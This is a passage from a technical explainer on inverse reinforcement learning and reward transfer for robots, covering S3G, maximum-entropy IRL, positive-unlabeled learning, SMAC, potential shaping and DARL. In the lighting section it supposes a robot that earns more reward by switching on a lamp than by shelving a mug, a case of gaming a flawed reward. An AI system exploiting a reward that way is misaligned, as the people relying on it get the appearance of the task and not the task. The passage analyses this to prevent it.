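3. Run the current policy in the unlabeled settings $U$ and add those runs to the samples.
4. Adjust the reward model to raise the scores of the demonstrations relative to the samples.
5. Train the policy in $U$ on the updated reward model, with the same bonus for variety.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then keep the final policy.

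The laboratory's reward measurements are used only in step 1. The reward model learns only from what the trained policy did, so it loses some information, such as how much worse one laboratory run was than another. But it can learn from the home runs, which have no scores. A model fitted to the laboratory's scores by regression can't use those runs.

### Why better runs should be more likely

Inverse RL needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. If it assumed that the demonstrator always makes the best possible run, one clumsy movement would rule out the true reward. S3G uses *maximum-entropy* inverse RL, which assumes that better runs are exponentially more likely:

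$$p(\tau)=\frac{\exp(R_\phi(\tau))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(R_\phi(\tau'))$$

Here $R_\phi(\tau)$ is the total reward that the model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to the run $\tau$. The *partition function* $Z$ adds up the exponentials for every run the agent could make, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose only three runs are possible, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so $Z$ is 11.11 and the runs have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With only two possible runs, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. (If the outcomes of actions are partly random, each term also includes the probability of those outcomes.)

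Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. This distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions over runs with the same average reward, hence the name.

Training makes the $N$ demonstrations as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of $p(\tau)$ and averaging gives the objective to maximise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_\phi(\tau_i)-\log Z$$

As with preference labels, adding the same constant to every reward does not help, so the model can improve only by raising the demonstrations' rewards relative to those of other runs.

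### Estimating the partition function

A robot arm can make far too many different runs for anyone to add them all up. Importance sampling replaces the sum with an average over $M$ runs that some policy actually made:

$$Z\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(R_\phi(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability that the policy would produce that run. Dividing by it corrects for the policy producing some runs more often than others. When the dynamics are random, the transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator and cancel, so the team needs only the policy's action probabilities.

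The estimate is right on average, but it can be very poor if the policy rarely makes the runs that contribute most to the partition function. Suppose there are 100 possible runs, of which one succeeds and earns a reward of 5 and the other 99 earn 0. The true partition function is $e^5+99$, or about 247. If the policy picks runs uniformly at random, ten runs have a 90% chance of missing the success, and the estimate is then exactly 100. If they include it once, the estimate is about 1,574. If the policy instead makes the successful run half of the time and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, the estimate is an average of values that are about 297 for each success and 198 for each failure, so even a few runs give an estimate close to 247.

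A good estimate of $Z$ therefore requires a policy that already does well under the current reward model, but training the reward model requires a good estimate of $Z$. *Guided cost learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) handles this by alternating between policy updates and reward updates. Each policy update makes high-reward runs more common in the next batch of samples, which improves the estimate of $Z$ for the next reward update. S3G alternates in the same way, but it does so in the unlabeled settings and uses the agent's own laboratory runs instead of human demonstrations.

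Finn and colleagues updated the policy with a version of guided policy search, which they chose because it learns from relatively few samples. The method fits a simple controller for each starting position, using a linear model of the dynamics estimated from recent runs, and then trains one neural network to reproduce what all the controllers do. S3G used between 550 and 2,000 samples per task, including both labeled and unlabeled ones.

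### The sign of the entropy bonus

The paper prints the policy objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\mathcal{M}\in U}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\tilde R_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

where $\tilde R_\phi$ is the learned reward and $\mathcal{H}$ the policy's entropy, and it describes the goal as maximising expected reward with an entropy term added. Read literally, the minus sign rewards the agent for being as predictable as possible. The formula for the simple controllers in the paper's appendix has the same sign.

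The maximum-entropy model requires a plus. To see this, measure how far the policy's distribution over runs is from $p(\tau)$ with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p(\tau)]=-\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_\phi(\tau)]+\log Z$$

The policy can't change $\log Z$, so it minimises the divergence by maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_\phi(\tau)]+\mathcal{H}(\pi)$. The minus sign would be correct for a cost that the agent minimises, and it may be left over from such a formula. Anyone reimplementing S3G should add the entropy to the reward.

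The same derivation explains the entropy bonus in step 1. A policy trained on reward plus entropy should produce runs with probability roughly proportional to $\exp(R)$, which is what the inverse RL step assumes about its demonstrator. Human demonstrations may not satisfy this assumption.

### Four tasks in simulation

Finn and colleagues compared S3G with three alternatives. The "RL policy" trains only in the labeled conditions, "reward regression" is the frozen reward model of the previous section, and the "oracle" gets the true reward everywhere. The test conditions included both labeled and unlabeled ones.

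| Task | Labeled settings | Unlabeled settings | RL policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point around an obstacle | Obstacle height 0.2 | Height 0.5 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach a target with a two-link arm | Arm mass up to $7\times10^1$ | Up to $7\times10^3$ | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Reach a target seen in an image | Limited range of targets | Wider range | 69% | Lower than S3G | 92% | 100% |
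| Jump a wall (cheetah-like robot) | Wall 0.2 m high | 0.5 m high | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

Success meant getting within 5 centimetres of the goal in the first three tasks and clearing the wall completely in the cheetah task. S3G beat the RL policy by 14 points on the obstacle task and by 23 on each of the others. It also beat regression on all four tasks, by 50 points on the obstacle but only 6 on the cheetah. On the obstacle and first arm tasks, regression did worse than the RL policy, which had no practice outside the laboratory. Practising with a poor reward model can therefore be worse than not practising.

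Surprisingly, an agent given the true reward (the oracle) succeeded on the obstacle task about half as often as S3G. It also did worse than the RL policy, which never practised with the tall obstacle. The agent couldn't sense the obstacle's height, so it needed one path that cleared every height. Finn and colleagues attribute the oracle's poor result to *shaping*, meaning how well a reward guides the agent towards the goal. The true reward specified the goal correctly but may have given poor guidance around the obstacle. The learned reward came from whole successful runs, so it could also favour the intermediate steps. This fits the poor result for regression, since an accurate copy of a badly shaped reward is also badly shaped.

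The number of samples may also have contributed. On the obstacle task, the oracle trained on 250 samples, while S3G used 250 labeled and 300 unlabeled ones. On the first arm task, the oracle used 300 samples and S3G used 1,100. The oracle is therefore not a reliable upper limit on these two tasks. Comparing S3G with regression is fairer, because they used equal numbers of samples on three tasks and similar numbers on the image task.

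The evidence is still thin. Results for the obstacle, the first arm task and the cheetah are averages over three random seeds, and the published success rates have no measure of spread, so the 6-point lead on the cheetah may well be luck. All four tasks ran in a simulator, and although Finn and colleagues argued that S3G would probably work on a physical robot because similar methods had already learned on real arms, they did not test it. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a physical robot arm did learn by inverse RL, but from supplied demonstrations rather than its own laboratory runs.

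### How the laboratory's lighting can take over the reward

In S3G, every demonstration comes from a labeled setting, while most of the runs it is compared with soon come from unlabeled ones. The reward model can therefore use any difference between the settings to score the demonstrations higher, even one unrelated to the task. None of the four tasks tests this directly, and the following calculation is an illustration that does not come from Finn and colleagues.

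Suppose the mug robot's reward model has two inputs, whether the mug ended up on the shelf and whether the room has the laboratory's bright lighting. Its score for a run is

$$R(\tau)=a\cdot\text{task}+b\cdot\text{lighting}$$

where each input is 0 or 1, and both weights start at zero. There are two laboratory runs, both successful and both brightly lit. There are four home runs, one of them successful and none with that lighting. S3G puts all six in the sample collection, and for simplicity they all have the same probability $q$.

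The gradient for each weight is the average of its input over the demonstrations, minus its average over the samples, where each sample counts in proportion to $\exp(R)$. At the start every $\exp(R)$ is 1, so the samples count equally:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}=1-\frac{3}{6}=0.5,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=1-\frac{2}{6}\approx0.67$$

After one step of size 1, the task has a weight of 0.5 and the lighting has a weight of 0.67. The lighting gets the larger weight because it separates laboratory from home perfectly, while one of the runs at home also completed the task.

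The lighting weight also slows down what the model learns about the task. Working out the samples' shares for any weights gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}=\frac{3}{2e^{a+b}+e^{a}+3}$$

The 3 in the numerator comes from the three failed home runs, which are the only evidence that completing the task matters. With the task weight still at zero, the gradient shrinks quickly as the lighting weight rises:

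| Lighting weight $b$ | Gradient on the task weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

When the lighting weight is high, the sample averages depend almost entirely on the two laboratory runs, and the failures at home hardly count. Both laboratory runs completed the task, so the sample average for the task approaches the demonstrations' average of 1, and the difference between the two disappears.

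After ten steps on the same six runs, the task weight reaches about 1.40 and the lighting weight 2.32. Without the lighting input, the task weight would have reached 2.26. At home the lighting input is always 0, so the reward there depends only on the task weight. If a quarter of the robot's home runs succeed at first, a maximum-entropy policy trained on the task weight of 1.40 would succeed 57% of the time, compared with 76% for the weight of 2.26. The result is worse if the robot can reach a lamp, because a brightly lit failure scores 2.32 and a success in ordinary light scores 1.40. The robot would then earn more reward by turning on the light than by shelving the mug.

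In this example, leaving the laboratory runs out of the samples would keep the lighting weight from affecting the task gradient. But no remaining sample would have the laboratory's lighting, so the gradient on that weight would stay at 1 and the weight would grow throughout training.

The simulated tasks had few such shortcuts. In three of them, the observations left out what differed between the labeled and unlabeled settings, such as the arm's mass, although a heavy arm may still have moved differently. The images in the fourth task showed the target's position, and S3G did well on it, but images of a simulated arm and target are much simpler than a photograph of a kitchen.

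### Keeping the reward model on the task

The problem gets worse as the robot improves. If all four home runs succeed, the starting gradient on the task weight is $1-6/6=0$, while the gradient on the lighting weight is still 0.67, so the reward model can learn only from the lighting. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in a related method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's and supplies the reward. Early in training, the discriminator can use either task-relevant or irrelevant features. Once the agent does the task nearly as well as the expert, only the irrelevant features still separate them. The paper found that GAIL discriminators do use such features and that this hurts the agent's performance. Its proposed method, TRAIL, constrains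 the discriminator to patterns relevant to the task.

One way to impose such a constraint is to compare frames from before anything relevant has happened. The first frames of a laboratory run and a home run differ in lighting, furniture and camera angle, but the robot hasn't touched the mug in either. If training penalises the reward model for scoring those frames differently, the model can no longer rely on the lighting. The method depends on the team choosing the frames well. For example, if the laboratory mugs always start closer to the shelf, the penalty would also discourage the model from using distance to the shelf.

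*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds a penalty that discourages reliance on features whose connection with the label changes from one part of the data to another. The same problem is familiar in image classification, where a classifier may learn to recognise the ground because photographs of cows mostly show grass and photographs of camels mostly show sand. If every laboratory run is brightly lit and no run in a home is, the connection between lighting and the label never changes, so the penalty does not discourage reliance on lighting.

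The simplest fix is to vary the laboratory conditions. Suppose the team turns off the bright lights for one of the two laboratory runs. The starting gradient on the lighting weight falls from 0.67 to $0.5-1/6\approx0.33$, while the gradient on the task weight stays at 0.5, so the task has the stronger signal from the first step. This works for differences that the team can think of and reproduce, such as lighting and tablecloths, but a laboratory can't easily reproduce every kitchen.

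### Unscored runs that were in fact successes

A reward model can also go wrong when unlabeled runs succeed, by scoring success lower as the robot improves. Reward models are commonly trained as classifiers, with the laboratory successes as positive examples and everything the robot does elsewhere as negative. VICE, an early success classifier, similarly used the states its policy reached as negatives. Suppose the classifier's only input is whether the mug is on the shelf, and the two sets have equal weight. If a quarter of the runs in the home succeed, it scores a success at $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$. If they all succeed, the score falls to $1/(1+1)=0.5$, because the classifier can no longer distinguish the robot's successes from the laboratory successes.

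*Positive-unlabeled learning* treats the home runs as a mixture of successes and failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) applied it to reward models, and *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) sets out the loss. Let $\mathcal{D}_E$ be the successful demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}_F$ the failures and $\eta$ the proportion of successes. If the team had labeled failures, the loss for a reward model $R$ with outputs between 0 and 1 would be

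$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log R(s)]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}[-\log(1-R(s))]$$

The team has no labeled failures, only the unlabeled set $\mathcal{D}_U$. A share $\eta$ of that set consists of successes and the rest of failures, so an average over it is the same mixture of the two averages. Subtracting the successes' part leaves the failures' part:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}[-\log(1-R(s))]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1-R(s))]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log(1-R(s))]$$

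After this substitution, the loss no longer depends on labeled failures. Minimising it separately for each state gives $R(s)=\eta\,p_E(s)/p_U(s)$, where $p_E$ and $p_U$ are the state's frequencies in the demonstrations and the unlabeled set. If a quarter of the home runs succeed and $\eta=0.25$, a success scores $0.25\times1/0.25=1$ and a failure scores 0, as they should.

The team has to supply $\eta$. If it guesses 0.1 when the true share of successes is 0.25, a success scores 0.4, which is too low but still higher than a failure. If the guess is too high, the loss subtracts more successes than the unlabeled set contains and can fall without limit. The 2020 paper set $\eta$ to 0.5 throughout. One value could stay valid there because the unlabeled data were fixed, but when a robot keeps practising, its share of successes changes as it learns.

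Positive-unlabeled learning also doesn't correct for differences in lighting, because it assumes that successes in the unlabeled set look like the demonstrated ones. If the reward model can distinguish the laboratory by its brighter lighting, no home success resembles any demonstration, so $p_E$ is zero for all of them and they score 0, the same as failures. A team would need to remove or constrain the irrelevant features before using this method.

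### Practising without rewards on many tasks

S3G infers the reward of one task. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (Pong, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies *meta-reinforcement learning*, which aims to train agents that can pick up new tasks from a few attempts. In the paper's set-up, people score a collection of recorded attempts at many tasks once, and the agent then practises on its own with no further scores.

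Their method, semi-supervised meta actor-critic (SMAC), trains a network called the encoder to compress a batch of scored steps $h$ from one task into a short vector $z$, which stands for the task. A second network, the reward decoder $r_\phi(s,a,z)$, predicts the reward for any state and action under that task. The two train together on the recorded data by minimising

$$\sum_{(s,a,r)\in h}\big(r-r_\phi(s,a,z)\big)^2+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

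where $q(z\mid h)$ is the encoder's distribution over vectors and $p(z)$ is a fixed one. The KL term keeps the two close, so that a vector drawn from $p(z)$ still represents a plausible task. A policy and a critic, which also take $z$ as input, learn from the same recordings.

During the unscored practice, the agent samples a vector from $p(z)$ and acts according to it. SMAC then encodes a recorded batch from one of the training tasks, and the decoder uses this encoding to predict the new steps' rewards for that task. The policy and critic keep training on these predicted rewards, but the encoder and decoder stay frozen because there are no new true rewards to learn from.

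Without this practice, an agent trained only on recordings can misinterpret its own behaviour. Pong and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves smoothly when a person steers it in the recordings but jitters under the learned policy. The jitter may not stop the robot from exploring, but the encoder wasn't trained on such movements, so it produces vectors unlike those the policy was trained on. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run in whichever direction the task specified. Before the practice, it ran in many directions when its vectors came from recordings, but only up and to the left when they came from its own exploration. After the practice, it ran in many directions in both cases.

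They tested SMAC on six sets of simulated tasks, with four random seeds each. The unscored practice improved performance on new tasks in all six, often to about the level of an agent that received true rewards while practising. In the hardest set, a robot arm pushed buttons, opened drawers and moved objects. Its recordings covered 50 training tasks with 50 attempts each, and the arm had done the rewarded task in only 46% of those attempts. Removing the rule that keeps SMAC's policy close to the recorded actions reduced performance most on these tasks.

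A frozen reward decoder is a form of reward regression, which did badly on two of the tasks in Finn and colleagues' experiments. SMAC's decoder probably did better because of what changed between the labeled and unlabeled data. SMAC's agent practised in the same simulated environments that produced its recordings, so the main change was in its own movements. The recordings also covered a range of tasks and included many poor attempts. S3G's unlabeled settings had taller obstacles and heavier arms than any labeled setting. Pong and colleagues suggest that predicting rewards generalises more easily than choosing actions, and their results support this for new movements in familiar surroundings. They did not test it in a new building with a new camera view.

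SMAC also needs true rewards again when a new task arrives. In the locomotion tests, the agent adapted over three episodes of 200 steps each, and the encoder needed the rewards from those steps to infer the task. Pong and colleagues consider it reasonable for a person to score a handful of attempts by hand. They name as a limitation that the unscored practice has to be safe without supervision, since a robot that breaks mugs while it practises would still need someone to watch it.

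## Judging whether an inferred reward survives a change of dynamics

Inverse RL methods such as S3G choose a reward because it explains behaviour in the laboratory. Even a reward that explains this behaviour perfectly can favour the wrong behaviour under new dynamics, for instance when the arm is heavier.

An inferred reward can fail under new dynamics because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero in every state makes all policies equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping. But an inferred reward that contains shaping may stop working when the dynamics change.

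### Two rewards that agree until the wiring changes

Krack and colleagues used potential shaping on purpose, as a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$. Their $\Phi$ was a reward model's score, but any function of the state will do. If the attempt has no fixed end, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

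because each step's first term cancels the next step's second term. The total depends only on the starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three cells with the commands "left" and "right", and stays where it is if it hits a wall. It earns 1 for each step that it begins in cell 3 and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma=0.9$. The best policy is always to command "right", which is worth 8.1 from cell 1, 9 from cell 2 and 10 from cell 3. Now use these three values as $\Phi$. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, point out that a reward model whose only inputs are the state and the command can still contain shaping, if it has implicitly learned where each command leads:

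$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(T(s,a))-\Phi(s)$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the cell that command $a$ leads to in the original corridor.

| Cell | True reward, either command | Shaped reward for "right" | Shaped reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |

In this corridor, the shaped reward is as good as the true one. Starting from cell 2, always going right earns 9 under the true reward and 0 under the shaped one, while always going left earns 0 under the true reward and −9 under the shaped one. Going right is better by 9 under both rewards.

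Then someone swaps the motor wires, so that "right" moves the robot left. Under the true reward, the best policy is to command "left", which takes the robot to cell 3. The shaped reward still penalizes "left" but not "right", so the robot commands "right", drives to cell 1 and stays there. Starting from cell 2, it earns 0 instead of 9. Training on this reward is no better than copying the laboratory's commands.

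Giving the reward model the actual next state as a third input doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the original corridor, "right" never moves the robot from cell 2 to cell 1, so the demonstrations don't constrain the model's score for that step. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the rewards of steps with zero probability can take any value without affecting behaviour.

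Changing the discount factor can cause the same trouble, even if the corridor doesn't change. If the shaping used $\gamma_1$ and the new policy trains with $\gamma_2$, the bonuses no longer cancel, and each arrival in a state $s'$ earns an extra $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\Phi(s')$. Suppose $\gamma_1$ is 0.9 and $\Phi$ is −100 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward favours the right policy if $\gamma_2$ is also 0.9, but if $\gamma_2$ is 0.99, every step that ends in cell 1 earns an extra 9 points, far more than the 1 point for being in cell 3.

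### What one demonstrator reveals, and what two reveal

A demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. The entropy bonus makes behaviour more informative, because a demonstrator who also values variety will choose slightly worse actions slightly less often. If $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy, the best policy satisfies $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-v(s)$, where $Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and $v$ is the value of the state. A demonstrator who picks "right" nine times as often as "left" therefore values it more by $\lambda\ln 9$, or about $2.2\lambda$. Writing $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

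$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward that makes the policy optimal. Unlimited demonstrations would determine $\pi$, but they leave one free number for every state. One demonstrator therefore identifies the reward up to potential shaping.

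A second demonstrator with the same reward and different dynamics can supply the missing information. Each demonstrator gives a version of the formula with its own $v$, and both versions must produce the same $r$. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For an environment with transition matrices $T_a$, one for each action $a$, stack the blocks $I-\gamma T_a$ into a tall matrix $M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The two demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

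$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,M_1\;\;M_2\,\big]=2|\mathcal S|-1$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The matrix has $2|\mathcal S|$ columns, one for each unknown value, and the missing 1 accounts for the constant, which no behaviour can reveal. The original and rewired corridors pass the test, with a rank of 5 out of 6. Someone who watched a skilled driver in each corridor could therefore tell that cell 3 was the goal.

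Rolland and colleagues also consider two demonstrators in the same environment with different discount factors. The reward can be identified from their behavior up to a constant if the actions differ enough in where they lead, as they do in the corridor. Few people could say what discount factor they act on, but a team that trains its own laboratory agents sets the agents' discount factors.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with an *exogenous variable*, which changes on its own regardless of what the agent does. If sunlight in the kitchen is exogenous, the inferred reward can contain any bonus for sunlight, because the robot's behavior doesn't affect how much of the bonus it receives. The bonus would be harmless in another kitchen lit only by the sun, but it could do harm in one where the robot can switch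 on a lamp and the reward model can't tell lamplight from sunlight.

### Restricting the reward

A team can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming something about the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, any preference between two actions must come from where they lead. In cell 2 of the corridor, the formula then becomes

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(\text{right}\mid 2)}{\pi(\text{left}\mid 2)}=\gamma\big[v(3)-v(1)\big]$$

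The other cells give the remaining differences in $v$, so a single demonstrator determines the reward up to a constant. The condition on the transitions is the same as for two discount factors. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024), Amin, Jiang and Singh explored state-only rewards in 2017. Adversarial inverse RL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues published the same year, also assumes a state-only reward and learns it with a discriminator, as in GAIL.

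The state-only assumption fails if the true reward also depends on the commands themselves. Suppose the true reward penalizes hard grips because they crack mugs. A state-only model can explain the demonstrator's gentle grips only by lowering the score of the states that hard grips lead to. Under new dynamics, gentle grips might lead to those same states, and the learned reward would then wrongly penalize them.

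Another option is an *anchor action*, whose reward the team already knows in every state. For that action, the formula gives one equation and one unknown value per state, so it determines $v$ and therefore all the other rewards. For the mug robot, the anchor could be standing still, if the laboratory has measured its reward. If the team guesses the anchor's reward wrongly, the error carries over to every other action's reward.

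Skalse and Abate showed that, without such restrictions, a reward inferred from one demonstrator is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward after a change in dynamics or discount factor. This holds for all three usual models of how behaviour relates to reward: the demonstrator always acts optimally, favours better actions without being perfect, or maximises reward plus entropy. If only the starting states change, the optimal policies stay the same, provided the demonstrations cover every state, as their analysis assumes.

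Their result is about exact equality. They expect the optimal policies to be similar if the dynamics change only a little, but they did not analyse that case. They also note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. The result is consistent with the rank condition, which needs a second demonstrator.

### A reward with the wrong sign

The rank condition assumes that the team knows exactly how often each demonstrator takes each action. In practice the team has a limited number of recordings, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed a small example in which this makes a large difference. Their example has two states and two actions. Here the states are a mug on the counter and a mug on the shelf, and the actions are the commands "leave" and "lift". The true reward is 1 for each step that the mug begins on the shelf, the discount factor is 0.9 and the weight on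 entropy is 1. The inferred reward is −1 for each such step.

In laboratory A, the mug ends up on the counter 75% of the time, whichever command the robot is given. A demonstrator who values variety therefore uses each command half of the time under either reward, so the wrong reward fits the demonstrations perfectly.

In laboratory B, the mug ends up on the counter 25% of the time, unless the demonstrator commands "leave" when the mug is on the counter, which raises the chance to $25\%+\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5 percentage points, the demonstrator commands "leave" there 48.8% of the time, while the wrong reward predicts 51.2%. The team would need about 1,900 recorded choices in that state for the gap to reach two standard errors. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero, so with unlimited data the team would find the right sign.

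In a home, "leave" keeps the mug on the counter and "lift" puts it on the shelf, where it stays. A policy trained on the true reward lifts the mug with a probability of 79% at each step. A policy trained on the wrong reward leaves it on the counter 96% of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, the second policy loses about 4.81 points out of a possible 16.2, including the entropy bonus. The whole loss comes from attempts that start on the counter, which lose 9.6 points each. (The paper's formula for this environment seems to have a misprint. As printed, it gives a loss of about 1.14, while the version described here reproduces the published 4.81.)

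### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no rank condition with the angle between two subspaces. If the rewards of all state-action pairs are written as one vector, the shaping changes that behaviour in a given environment can't reveal form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. Demonstrators in two environments leave open only the changes that lie in both subspaces. If the angle between the subspaces is small, some changes lie in one and almost in the other, and a small error in the recorded behaviour can hide them.

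*Principal angles* measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. Every subspace here contains the constant rewards, so the first angle is always zero. The second, $\theta_2$, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. For laboratories A and B, $\theta_2$ is about 1.9° when $\beta$ is 5 points and 36° when $\beta$ is 75 points, the most the example allows.

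For two demonstrators, suppose each one's behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under the inferred reward. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of the true return, where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the size of the problem. With the same constants, the bound for a $\beta$ of 5 points is about 350 times looser than for 75 points.

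For one demonstrator in environment $P^0$, the guarantee covers only similar environments. The loss in a new environment $P$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_P=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0,P)\Big\}$$

Here $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the two environments, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards the team considers possible. The second term remains even if the team knows the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly ($\hat\varepsilon=0$). The team wants either a large angle between the environments where it collects behaviour or a small angle between its laboratory and the homes.

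Two environments can look very different and still have a small angle between them. In laboratory A the mug usually ends up on the counter and in laboratory B on the shelf, but in both the robot's commands hardly affect where it ends up. A difference between environments helps when it changes the effect of the commands.

The two bounds are too loose to use as numerical estimates. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and an entropy weight of 1, one factor alone in the bound for two demonstrators is about $2\times10^{12}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say their constants are worst-case and that later work might improve them. They also tested the prediction in a windy gridworld, with one demonstrator facing a north wind and the other an east wind. As the wind got stronger, the angle grew, and the inferred reward transferred better both to a south wind and to a windless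 grid with shuffled commands.

### Two methods for transferring a reward

Luo and colleagues tried to prevent shaping from entering the reward. A model's scores can include $\Phi(T(s,a))$ only if the model can predict the next state from the current state and the command. Their method, DARL, therefore encodes the state and the command separately and trains both encoders to keep as little information about the next state as possible. The discriminator works as in GAIL but receives only the encodings.

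DARL also averages 100 copies of the discriminator, saved at regular intervals during training. The final copy was last updated on an agent nearly as good as the demonstrator, so it may no longer score an unskilled agent correctly. Luo and colleagues confirmed this with GAIL on a simulated cheetah-like robot, where the final discriminator gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour.

The DARL experiments used four simulated walking and running robots. The reward was learned under normal gravity, and new policies were then trained on it while gravity varied between about half and nearly twice its normal strength. The measure, *reward consistency*, is the share of policy updates for which the learned and true rewards agree on whether the policy improved.

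| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as policies trained on the true one. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each method's consistency is calculated from the policies its own reward produced. The state-only version of AIRL may also have done worse because the standard versions of these tasks penalize large motor commands.

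The main practical problem is choosing how strongly to penalize next-state information. On the half-cheetah, with no penalty, the method could learn a policy under the original gravity but nothing under the changed gravity. Too strong a penalty removed information that the reward needed. Luo and colleagues could see this because they had the true reward in both conditions. A team without rewards in the homes would have to tune the penalty in a laboratory with altered dynamics and hope that the setting carries over to the homes.

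In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) use an anchor action with a known reward to settle the ambiguity in the reward, and study the error that remains from fitting. The usual procedure estimates the reward from the demonstrations, then solves for the best policy in the new environment as if that estimate were exact, so any error in the estimate carries directly into the second step.

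Their *coupled* method solves both stages together. Let $q_1$ be the value estimates in the laboratory, from which the method computes the reward, and $q_2$ those in the new environment. Each set must satisfy an equation, which can be written $b_1(q_1)=0$ and $b_2(q_1,q_2)=0$. Let $A$ be the operation that turns $q_1$ into a reward, by subtracting the anchor action's value in each state, and let $P_1$ be the laboratory's transitions when the agent always takes the anchor action. Solving the equations together is equivalent, close to the solution, to using a corrected second equation:

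$$\tilde b_2=b_2+A\,(I-\gamma_1P_1)^{-1}\,b_1$$

If $q_1$ is wrong by $\Delta$, then $b_2$ changes by $A\Delta$ and $b_1$ changes by $-(I-\gamma_1P_1)\Delta$. The correction therefore changes by $-A\Delta$, which cancels the change in $b_2$, but errors in the estimated transitions don't cancel.

They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, and changed the dynamics, discount factor and entropy weight between the two environments. With 2,500 episodes of demonstrations and the lowest entropy weight, coupling cut the mean squared error in state values from 83.38 to 6.74. *Regret*, which is how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The two-stage method had already found nearly the same policy, and its error was mainly in estimating that policy's value. The coupled method is therefore most useful to a team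 that has to predict how well a policy will do before using it.

### Checks before reusing an inferred reward

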